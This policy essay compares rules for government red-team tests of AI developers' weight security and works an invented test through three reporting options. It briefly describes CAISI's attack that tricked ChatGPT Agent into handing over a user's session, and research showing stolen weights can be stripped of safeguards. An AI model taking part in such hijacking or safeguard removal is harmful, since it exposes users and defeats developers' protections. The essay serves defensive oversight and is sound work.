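*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, is the strongest proposal. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before a company used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting work would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

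Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would carry out the checks.

The **FRONTIER Act** also relies on independent organisations, but its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version allowed the government to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment in some circumstances, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Unlike the revised version, the July version would also have overridden new state laws on audits and incident reports.

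The evaluators in these bills would mainly examine what a model can do. An evaluator inside the company would be well placed to see how it stores weights, but would need additional authority and different skills to test their security. Someone who can judge whether a model gives useful advice on making a virus can't necessarily tell whether an intruder could copy the model's weights.

Blocking a release is also a weak remedy for poor weight security, because a thief can copy the weights before the release. The SAFE AI Act's tests would come earlier, before internal use, but partly trained weights exist even before then. An order to halt development would reduce this risk if the government knew about the weak security in time.

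The table shows which existing and proposed rules would need a yes-or-no decision on how well a developer protects its weights.

| Rule | What it asks for | Yes-or-no decision on weight security? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Measures against attackers that the developer names | Only if the Commission opens a case |
| California and New York | Published framework and incident reports | Only if the state pursues a violation |
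| Illinois, from 2028 | Annual independent audit | Probably on whether the developer keeps its own promises |
| Section 1513 | Security requirements in defence contracts | Yes, if the Pentagon makes a certificate or status a condition |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government tests and safety standards | If the standards include weight security |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Approval before release | If approval depends on weight security |
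| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Evaluations, with power to block a model | If the government can block a model because of poor security |

### What government testers have examined

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test models with developers' cooperation. They measure dangerous capabilities and try to get past the safeguards that stop a model from helping criminals. Neither appears to have published a test of whether an intruder could steal a developer's weights.

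The closest published example is CAISI's 2025 test of a product, ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that uses a computer on a person's behalf. CAISI found two new flaws. By exploiting both and tricking the AI model, an attacker could take control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

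CAISI's work produced findings and a fix but no grade, much like a small-scale bank test. It shows that a government institute can find security flaws that a leading developer has missed, and that the developer will accept the help. But the testers attacked a product that OpenAI had given them to examine, and access to a user's session falls far short of access to the model weights.

The NSA now has the largest role in the United States. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order from June 2026, directs the agency to help develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. The order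 rules out using this process as a compulsory licence. It requires suitable protection against cyber attack and insiders when the government receives access, but does not set up a test of the developer's own defences.

*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director didn't name the companies taking part. The agency may do more than the order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect turn this practice into law.

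Fear of theft contributed to one such intervention. The administration asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption, after Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had made unexpectedly fast progress. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials worried that China could steal the work, and adds that the companies are responsible for their own security. It is unclear whether all three paused. The NSA could have tested their defences in secret, but there is no public evidence that it did, so outsiders can't tell whether the officials were responding to a known weakness or to the lack of any test.

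## Choosing how a government test of weight security should report

A government team that attacks an AI developer's live systems will probably come back with a list of weaknesses. Somebody has to decide beforehand what that list obliges the developer to do. There are three main options:

- **Findings only.** The developer receives the findings and plans its own repairs, as a bank does after a CBEST or TIBER-EU test.
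- **Failure on any capture.** The developer fails if the testers capture a flag and passes if they don't.
- **Findings with a stop condition.** The developer receives the findings, and one type of result, defined in advance, also obliges it to halt an activity until a retest shows that it has fixed the weakness.

The stop condition suits weight security best, mainly because it shortens the time a proven route to the weights stays open. But it gives developers new reasons to weaken the test, so the government has to make several decisions that banks make for themselves in financial tests.

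### How AI developers differ from banks

The theft of weights can't be undone, unlike much of the damage an attack does to a bank. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this took relatively few extra training examples and left the model's abilities intact. This favours a rule that takes effect within days, but it doesn't by itself favour a grade, because a developer that fails the test and changes nothing is no safer.

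The most dangerous attacker is probably a foreign state. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes an adversary whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known, and Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial testing company can fully imitate one. If a weaker team succeeds, a state almost certainly could too, but the weaker team's failure is only weak evidence that a state would fail. The test is therefore a better basis for a stop condition, which the testers' success would trigger, than for a certificate.

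The threat from states is also a reason to use government testers. In a RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out that some government teams can draw on secret intelligence about foreign attackers. Government teams can also spend longer on a test. A team from the US cyber security agency CISA spent eight months testing one federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two to three months.

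The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* puts the number of US companies at the frontier at three to six. The Bank of England could hide its firms among 13 tests in 2025, but a review of four developers would give them little anonymity, because each could rule itself out and guess which rival had which weakness. A spy who read that one of the four had left its backups unprotected could try all four. This is a reason to publish less about weaknesses. Having few developers also makes close follow-up practical. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank groups, and the same staffing for six AI developers would take 90 to 120 people.

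After a bank test, the findings go to a supervisor who already knows the bank and can order repairs. AI developers have no such supervisor. The essay argues that supervisors have leverage because they can punish, and that without this power they would only watch a failure unfold. An agency that received only findings from an AI developer would be in roughly that position today. A rule fixed in advance can replace some of a supervisor's judgement, but somebody still needs the power to enforce it.

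Attack methods and developers' systems change within months. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold. This counts against both a three-year certificate and the three-year interval between bank tests. Gekker and colleagues think that continuous or nearly continuous attacks may be worth more than periodic ones, while Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep assessment once or twice a year for slower-moving matters, including a company's general security. A full test every year, with short retests in between, would be a reasonable compromise.

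Like a bank's red team report, the list of findings is worth stealing because it shows attackers where the weaknesses are. For this reason, *AI Integrity* (2026), which is mainly about tampering with models, proposes classifying the results of government tests and sharing only anonymised lessons with other companies. The risk of theft is a slight reason to report only a pass or fail, but the developer needs the findings to fix the weaknesses, so the practical answer is to let only a few people read them.

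### What others have proposed

Several proposals for AI developers borrow from bank supervision, certification or both. The closest to findings with a stop condition is SAFE-AI, a hypothetical plan by Mitch and colleagues that predates the draft SAFE AI Act and is separate from it. Government teams would attack the developers of high-risk models, and a regulator would set deadlines for repairs, for example 30 days for critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones. The regulator could fine developers that didn't comply. For repeated or severe violations, it could halt the training or deployment of frontier models until the developer fixed the critical problems. The regulator would decide case by case whether to order a halt, whereas a test result triggers a stop condition.

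Mitch and colleagues also describe an industry-run certification scheme with a public register. They expect it to achieve less security than government enforcement because a voluntary scheme may need lenient standards to attract members. This is their judgement rather than a measured result, but it fits what happened with the laxer website seals.

Gekker and colleagues want governments to attack developers' systems under agreed rules for scope, sensitive findings and repairs. Their example repair deadlines are shorter, at two weeks for urgent weaknesses and four weeks for high-priority ones. They also want retests to confirm that the repairs work. Three of them disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells such tests. That calls for caution about how much testing they recommend, but less about the deadlines.

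Brundage and colleagues propose combining findings with certification. Auditors would report conclusions and recommendations, and a "live" certificate would become invalid when something important changed. An appendix lists CBEST and TIBER-EU among existing penetration testing standards.

Other papers draw more on financial supervision than on penetration testing. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills makes the general case for officials with wide powers to gather information and considerable discretion. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, takes the bank reforms after 2008 as a model and starts from the problem that people can discover a risk without acting on it.

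*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) has the most detailed set of outcomes, though it deals with research done by AI systems, not theft. A conditional pass includes a deadline and names the manager responsible. Work whose repair the auditors have verified gets a separate status. A failure pauses the release, even for internal use, of every system that depends on the faulty work. A stop condition for weight security could similarly halt only what depends on the weakness.

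### What a slow repair costs

Suppose an open weakness carries a 10% chance per year that somebody uses it to steal the weights, though the real figure would differ between weaknesses. If the risk is the same every day, the chance of a theft within *t* years is 1 − 0.9^*t*. The chance of a theft before the weakness is fixed is then 7.6% if remediation takes nine months (*t* = 0.75) and 0.9% if it takes one month.

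| Time the weakness stays open | Where the period comes from | Chance of theft at 10% a year | Chance of theft at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Urgent repairs, Gekker and colleagues | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| 30 days | Critical repairs, Mitch and colleagues | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| 90 days | Moderate repairs, Mitch and colleagues | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| 22 weeks | Possible wait for a remediation plan under DORA | 4.3% | 25.4% |
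| 9 months | Middle of UK regulators' usual follow-up period | 7.6% | 40.5% |

The 22 weeks pass before the firm has committed to a date. For a test of weight security, the deadline for a critical repair should therefore run from the day the testers capture the flag, rather than the day somebody delivers a report.

The risks also add up. If a developer left four independent weaknesses of this kind open for nine months, the chance of a theft would be 27%.

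The same calculation shows when a halt is worth its cost. Suppose that halting an activity for a month costs the developer $500 million and removes a 0.9% chance of theft. The halt is worth the cost only if a theft would do more than about $57 billion of damage. If the developer can instead close the route for $5 million by disconnecting a few machines, that threshold falls to about $570 million. A stop condition should therefore halt only what is necessary to close the route.

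### An invented test

The developer in this example keeps its weights in a central store and limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second. A government red team has 16 weeks to attack the developer. The control team places a dummy file in the store, under the same protection as the real weights, so that the testers don't have to handle real ones. The file contains two terabytes of random numbers and a hidden mark.

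1. **Outside attacker.** The testers imitate a foreign intelligence service, and their flag is to open the dummy file. A false job offer gets their program onto an engineer's laptop in week 3. A gateway then keeps them out of the research network for five weeks. In week 9 they receive a leg-up, the account of one of the company's twelve network administrators. Through the backup system they open the dummy file in week 11, and nobody notices.
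2. **Insider.** A tester takes a job as a research engineer, with the same access as 400 colleagues. This access is the starting position and doesn't count as a leg-up, because any real insider would have it. The engineer may open files in the store, so the flag is to get a copy out of the company. The machines that evaluate new models turn out to be exempt from the traffic limit. In week 6 the tester uses one to send out the whole dummy file, which takes six days instead of the 18 that the limit would impose. An analyst sees the traffic on the fourth day, takes it for a large evaluation and closes the alert.
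3. **Supplier.** The testers send the data centre a manipulated software update in a supplier's name, hoping to open the dummy file from there. The developer's systems check the digital signature and reject the update twice. The testers may not break into the supplier itself, as a foreign state might, and they give up after four weeks.

The red team and the blue team together produce four findings.

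| Finding | Severity | How the testers used it | Root cause | Repair the developer proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation machines can send out a complete model | Critical | Insider, unaided | Somebody exempted them from the traffic limit two years ago, and nobody has reviewed the exemption | New evaluation system in nine months |
| Analysts can't tell a theft from an evaluation | High | Insider, unaided | They have no list of approved evaluations | Shared list in three weeks |
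| One backup key opens every model | High | Outside attacker, after a leg-up | An administrator can use the key without a colleague's approval | Separate keys and approval by two people in two months |
| Engineers can install any program on their laptops | Medium | Outside attacker, unaided | The company never restricted installation | List of permitted programs in four months |

The report should also describe the attacks that failed, and state that in the supplier's case the law ruled out the most obvious method.

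### The result under findings only

The developer receives all four findings and writes a remediation plan. The developer proposes to leave the machines as they are until the new system is ready, because ending the exemption at once would delay the evaluation of its next model. The government can object to the nine-month wait, but the test result doesn't oblige the developer to act sooner. The public learns, at most, that a test took place.

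The main objection here is Mehta's point about discovering a risk without acting on it. On the 10% assumption, the developer would be accepting a 7.6% chance of theft to avoid a delay. The developer gains from the faster work, but other people would suffer much of the damage from a theft.

Supporters of findings-only reporting can answer that a competent supervisor would not accept nine months. Mitch and colleagues studied seven sets of US security rules and found that regulators use penalties sparingly, because the threat of them is usually enough. Supporters can also cite the Dutch worry that immediate consequences discourage firms from undergoing demanding tests. These arguments are good where a supervisor has real powers. A government that created such a supervisor for AI developers would have much less need for an automatic rule.

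### The result under failure on any capture

The developer fails. It would have failed even if the insider had made no progress, because the outside attacker opened the dummy file with an administrator's account that the control team had handed over. If the insider had made no progress and the control team had refused to hand over that account, the developer would have passed, even though the backup key would still open every model.

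The consequences of failing depend on what the developer needs a pass for. If it needs one for a government contract, it may lose the contract, but losing it doesn't disconnect the evaluation machines. A sensible authority would share the findings along with the verdict, which would give the developer a strong reason to make repairs before the next test. The developer could still leave the route open in the meantime, since only the next result counts.

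This rule would probably fail every company. Testers who realistically imitate a foreign intelligence service will usually capture something, especially if they are given a leg-up. A government that relies on these companies would then have to exclude them all or abandon the rule, much as the Pentagon suspended outside certification when too few contractors had qualified.

The best reply is that if no developer can resist such an attacker, the public should know. Ministers would also find a failure harder to ignore than a list of technical findings. A pass/fail verdict therefore makes sense for a one-off exercise. In 1997, government testers in a US military exercise called Eligible Receiver attacked defence networks with publicly available tools. According to *AI Integrity*, the poor results led to the creation of what became US Cyber Command. In regular testing, though, a verdict that every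 developer fails would not show whether a developer had one weak route or twenty.

### The result with a stop condition

Suppose that before the test, the government had required the developer to close any route the testers used to capture a flag without a leg-up. The developer would have 48 hours to close the route, along with any other system that had the same weakness, and could reopen the route only after a retest in which the testers could no longer use it.

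The insider's capture of the dummy file triggers the condition while the other two scenarios are still running. The test manager confirms that the file left the company and that nobody helped the tester. The control team then disconnects the evaluation machines from the internet. It tells staff that it has found a faulty setting, which is true and keeps the test secret.

Engineers can still evaluate models, but getting the results out takes longer. After three weeks the developer has an interim system that lets out only small files of results. The testers spend five days trying the old route and variations of it, without success. The test manager then lifts the stop, and work on the permanent system continues. The dangerous route stayed open for two days after the government confirmed the capture. Under the 10% assumption, that makes the chance of theft 0.06% instead of 7.6%.

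A failed attack in a retest is better evidence of security than a failed attack in the original test, because the testers already know the route and only have to check whether it still works. They may still miss a new variation of it, so the next full test should include the same route.

The outside attacker's capture doesn't trigger a stop because it depended on an administrator's account. But a state could bribe or blackmail an administrator, so the government shortens the deadline for the backup key from two months to four weeks.

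The objection to this rule is that it brings back the incentive a pass mark gives developers to make the test easier, because a capture now costs the developer money. The developer could even offer leg-ups early, since a capture after a leg-up does not trigger the rule.

The government can deal with part of this by choosing the flags, the starting positions and the testers itself. Only the test manager should be able to approve a leg-up, and only after the deadline in the plan. If the leg-up gives the testers no more than an ordinary employee has, a capture should still count as unaided, because any insider could start from there. A narrow stop also gives the developer less reason to cheat, because it loses less by disconnecting some machines for three weeks than by halting a whole model. But the developer knows its systems better than the government does and can still conceal a weak one.

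The table compares the three rules for the same test.

| | Findings only | Failure on any capture | Findings with a stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer learns | All four findings | That it failed, and the findings if the government shares them | All four findings, and which route it must close |
| What the developer must do | Propose repairs and dates | Pass another test, or lose whatever depends on a pass | Close the insider's route in 48 hours, pass a retest, make the other repairs by fixed deadlines |
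| What the government learns | The findings and the developer's plan | That the testers captured a flag, and the details if it keeps them | The findings, and whether the repair of the critical one works |
| What the government must do | Judge the plan and press for faster repairs | Enforce the consequences of a failure | Confirm the capture, enforce the stop and provide a retest |
| What the public learns | That a test took place | That the developer failed | That a test took place and whether the developer missed a deadline |

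### Decisions to make before the test

The designer of the test has to settle at least the following points in advance, because a developer that has just lost its dummy file will dispute any rule left open, and a government about to buy that developer's products might do the same. The right-hand column shows workable choices for the invented test.

| Decision | Possible choice |
|---|---|
| Who sets the stop condition | The government, after consulting the developer |
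| What triggers it | The capture of a flag without a leg-up |
| Who may order a halt | The head of the testing agency, once the test manager has confirmed the capture |
| What the developer must halt | Use of the route, and of other systems with the same weakness |
| Deadlines | 48 hours to close a route, then two weeks for other critical findings, four weeks for high ones and 90 days for the rest |
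| Retest | Begins within seven days of the developer's request and lasts five days |
| Who sees the findings | The people making the repairs, the chief executive, one board committee, the test manager and the regulator |
| What the government publishes | Facts about the test and missed deadlines, but no weaknesses |

**Legal power.** The government needs a law, a licence or a contract to enforce a halt. A voluntary test could start with a contract in which the developer accepts the stop condition. *AI Integrity* suggests piloting the test with one or two volunteers, adding two or three companies in the second year, and possibly making it compulsory for large federal contractors by the third. If a developer could set or change the condition, it could drop its promise to stop when a halt became expensive, as Anthropic did with its broader promise to pause training.

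**The scope of a halt.** Mitch and colleagues would let the regulator halt training or deployment. Neither halt would have closed the route in the invented test, because the insider copied a file that was already in the store. Halting training would keep more valuable weights from arriving there, so it is a sensible next step if the developer can't close the route or misses the 48-hour deadline. The designer also has to consider side effects, because the evaluation machines may run the tests that show whether a new model is dangerous. If they do, the developer should not release the model until it has caught up on those tests.

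**Appeals.** *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* would let a company appeal, after which a separate team may conduct a new audit. A developer should have a similar right, for example if it believes a tester received unrecorded help. The stop should remain in force during the appeal, which should take days, not months.

**Retests.** The government also needs a deadline for retesting, because a developer that has repaired its systems would otherwise wait for testers at its own expense. Mitch and colleagues warn that US government red teams are short of staff and that CISA's red team lost people in early 2025. If the government can't send testers within seven days, an accredited company could carry out the retest, since repeating a known attack route takes less skill than finding it.

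**Access to the findings.** Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the board, the relevant executives and sometimes regulators, with redacted versions for others. Fewer people should see the findings of a weight security test, and the technical details should stay on the developer's premises, where officials can read them but not take copies. Classifying the findings would protect them further, but it could keep them from engineers who need them to make repairs and have no security clearance.

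**Publication.** *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders who work inside AI companies should report. It compares publishing nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary and a detailed report, and recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. It mainly covers how developers use AI internally, and mentions protecting weights only as a possible extension. A detailed report on weight security would help thieves more than one on internal AI use would.

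Charnock and colleagues point out that a bare statement also carries a risk, because readers may take it as evidence that the company's practices are adequate. The government could reduce this risk by publishing the length of the test, the attacker the testers imitated and any deadline the developer missed. It can name the developer, because anonymity offers little protection in such a small industry and these facts don't reveal a route of attack.

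The government shouldn't announce a stop while the attack route is still open. It should publish the number of stops only later, as a total across all developers. Otherwise, developers would advertise a test without a stop as a pass, which the contract should also forbid.
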